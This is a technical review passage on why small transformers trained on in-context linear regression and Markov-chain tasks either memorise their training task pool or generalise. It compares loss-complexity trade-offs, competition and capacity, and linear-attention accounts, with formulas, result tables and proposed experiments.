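*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers on linear tasks with d = 8 and 16 examples per prompt. With pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression during training, then rose to that of dMMSE. With 362 tasks or more, the models approached ridge regression and stayed close to it. The threshold number of tasks was roughly a hundred times higher for the eight-layer models of Raventós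 and colleagues with the same d, though the noise and the method of locating the threshold also differed.

Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow it from a theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights, in which the simpler solution is preferred as long as

(ln T)/T > (difference in loss)/(difference in complexity).

For example, if memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises the complexity by 100, the preference changes at about 117,000 samples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001, the preference changes at about 1.4 million samples. A larger pool delays memorisation because it makes dMMSE more complex and shrinks its advantage over ridge regression.

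Carroll and colleagues estimated each model's complexity from how quickly the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. For models that ended near dMMSE, complexity increased with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression around the pool size where the temporary generalisation began. It then levelled off above 32 tasks, which they had not expected from their explanation. The theory also implies that models always abandon ridge regression eventually, but those trained on large pools never did. Carroll and colleagues do not settle why, but suggest limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient training.

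Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar trade-off into a formula for a transformer's predictions. They treat each prediction as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, such as dMMSE, and a generalising one, such as ridge regression. The log-odds of the memorising predictor are

γT^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is its advantage in loss on the pool's tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its extra complexity, which they estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. (They count training steps, which are proportional to T.) The two predictors have equal weight when

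T = [ΔC/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC/ΔL would quadruple the time before memorisation takes over. With three parameters fitted to the transformers' outputs, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variation on average in linear regression.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the timing of memorisation on a simpler task, in which the model sees balls drawn from one of K urns and predicts the next ball. The time to memorisation grew faster than linearly with K, as expected, though the last two transitions departed from the fitted curve. Even with many urns, the models still moved towards memorisation, though slowly. They present this as evidence against the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the generalising predictor. The evidence is indirect because Raventós and colleagues studied linear regression.

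Wider networks memorised more. The formula can match this with a weaker complexity penalty, but the penalty is a fitted parameter, so the fit does not explain why width has this effect.

### Competition and capacity

A model may also generalise because the mechanism for generalising forms before the one for memorising. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied this with pools of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. A model could generalise by counting the transitions between symbols in the prompt, or it could identify which memorised chain the prompt came from.

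With 64 chains, the model used counting at first, and after about 1,000 steps memorised chains slowly replaced it. Park and colleagues fitted the mixture of methods using only sequences from the pool, yet it correctly predicted how the error on new chains would fall and then rise. Making the model's internal vectors four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for counting to appear from 64 to 1,024. Park and colleagues infer that wider models memorise sooner.

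Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested the effect of learning speed more directly. Their two-layer transformers learned to count transitions only when trained on about 94 or more chains. When they slowed the learning of part of the counting mechanism without changing the architecture, this threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold.

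Chance also affects the result. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same pool of 94 chains, from different random starting weights. Some soon learned to count transitions, while others still had not after 50,000 steps. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) derives a similar dependence on starting weights in a simplified model. Near this threshold, therefore, the pool and the architecture together do not determine the error on new tasks.

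With more than 94 chains, the models generalised first and could still memorise later. Gibson and colleagues found that the delay grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. If this held over the whole range, a model trained on 6,000 chains would take 36 times as long to memorise them as one trained on 1,000. Above about 7,000 chains, they expect the model never to memorise, because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since very slow memorisation looks the same as none in a finite experiment.

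### Models that cannot memorise individual tasks

Linear attention cannot express dMMSE, so it cannot first approach ridge regression and then switch to memorised tasks. Its error on new prompts can still rise during training, however. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* analyses linear attention during gradient training with a fresh task in every prompt, and finds that test error rises when there are few prompts and falls when there are many. More prompts prevent this kind of overfitting, but they make a fixed task pool easier to memorise.

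The architecture also matters among models that cannot store individual tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* compares its two learners on the same pool of 24 nonlinear tasks, with 32 input dimensions and 1,024 examples per prompt. One learner uses 559 fixed features, while the other has a learned nonlinear function and applies attention to the 32 original input dimensions. The true outputs have variance 1.

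| Learner | Test tasks | T = 36,864 | T = 1.2 million | Unlimited T (theory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Pool | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| Learned function | Pool | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Fixed features | New | 0.675 | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Learned function | New | 0.421 | 0.354 | 0.357 |

When trained on the same 24 tasks, one learner has nearly twice the other's error on new tasks, even with unlimited prompts. A likely reason is that 24 tasks can cover most of 32 input directions but only a small part of a 559-dimensional space. The fixed-feature learner has more parameters to fit the pool, so its error on pool tasks is lower once prompts are plentiful.

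The paper compares the two learners across different amounts of data and pool sizes. On pool tasks, the fixed-feature learner is better when T is large and K is small, but it loses that advantage as the pool grows. On new tasks, it is better only when prompts are scarce, in the range where the other learner's error reaches its double-descent peak, at about d² prompts. The fixed-feature learner's error peaks at about 559², or 312,000, prompts.

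Prompt length can also change which learner does better. Longer prompts at inference always help the fixed-feature learner but can harm the other learner, because it tuned its nonlinear function to the pretraining length. With 24 tasks and 12,288 pretraining prompts, the fixed-feature learner can be better when the pretraining and inference lengths differ greatly or are both long. With ample data and many tasks, each learner does best at a given inference length if its pretraining prompts had the same length.

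### Longer training at fixed K

The explanations lead to different expectations for a model that keeps receiving new prompts from the same pool.

| Explanation | Expected effect of longer training |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks (Raventós and colleagues) | Below the threshold, closer to dMMSE. Above it, closer to ridge regression |
| Order of statistics (Turnbull and Simon) | Memorisation eventually, but later if the pool is closer to normal |
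| Loss against complexity (Carroll and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues) | Memorisation eventually, but later if the pool is larger |
| Competition and capacity (Gibson and colleagues) | Memorisation up to a pool size that depends on the model, and lasting generalisation beyond it |
| Linear attention (Lu and colleagues) | No memorisation of individual tasks. The error settles at a level that depends on the directions the pool covers |

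Comparing pools of equal size but different shape could test whether the time to memorisation is better explained by the order in which a model learns statistics or by the trade-off between loss and complexity. Researchers would need to match the pools so that dMMSE has the same complexity and the same advantage over ridge regression on each pool's own tasks. Memorisation would then take the same time for every pool under the trade-off, but longer for pools with smaller higher-order cumulants under Turnbull and Simon's account.

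The transformer experiment comes close to this test, although it matched only the mean and covariance. The result fits poorly with a measure of complexity based on compression. A symmetric pool of 256 tasks can be described by 128 vectors and the instruction to add their negatives, so by that measure it should be easier to memorise, but the transformers memorised it later.

To test whether capacity is the obstacle, researchers could train a narrow and a wide transformer on the same pool, just larger than the size at which the narrow one seems to stop memorising. If it is, the wide model should memorise the pool while the narrow one continues to generalise. No finite run can show that a model will never memorise, but researchers can measure which way its predictions are moving. Training the same transformer for much longer on both linear regression and the urn task would show whether Raventós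 et al. and Wurgaft et al. disagree because of the type of task or because training stopped too early.
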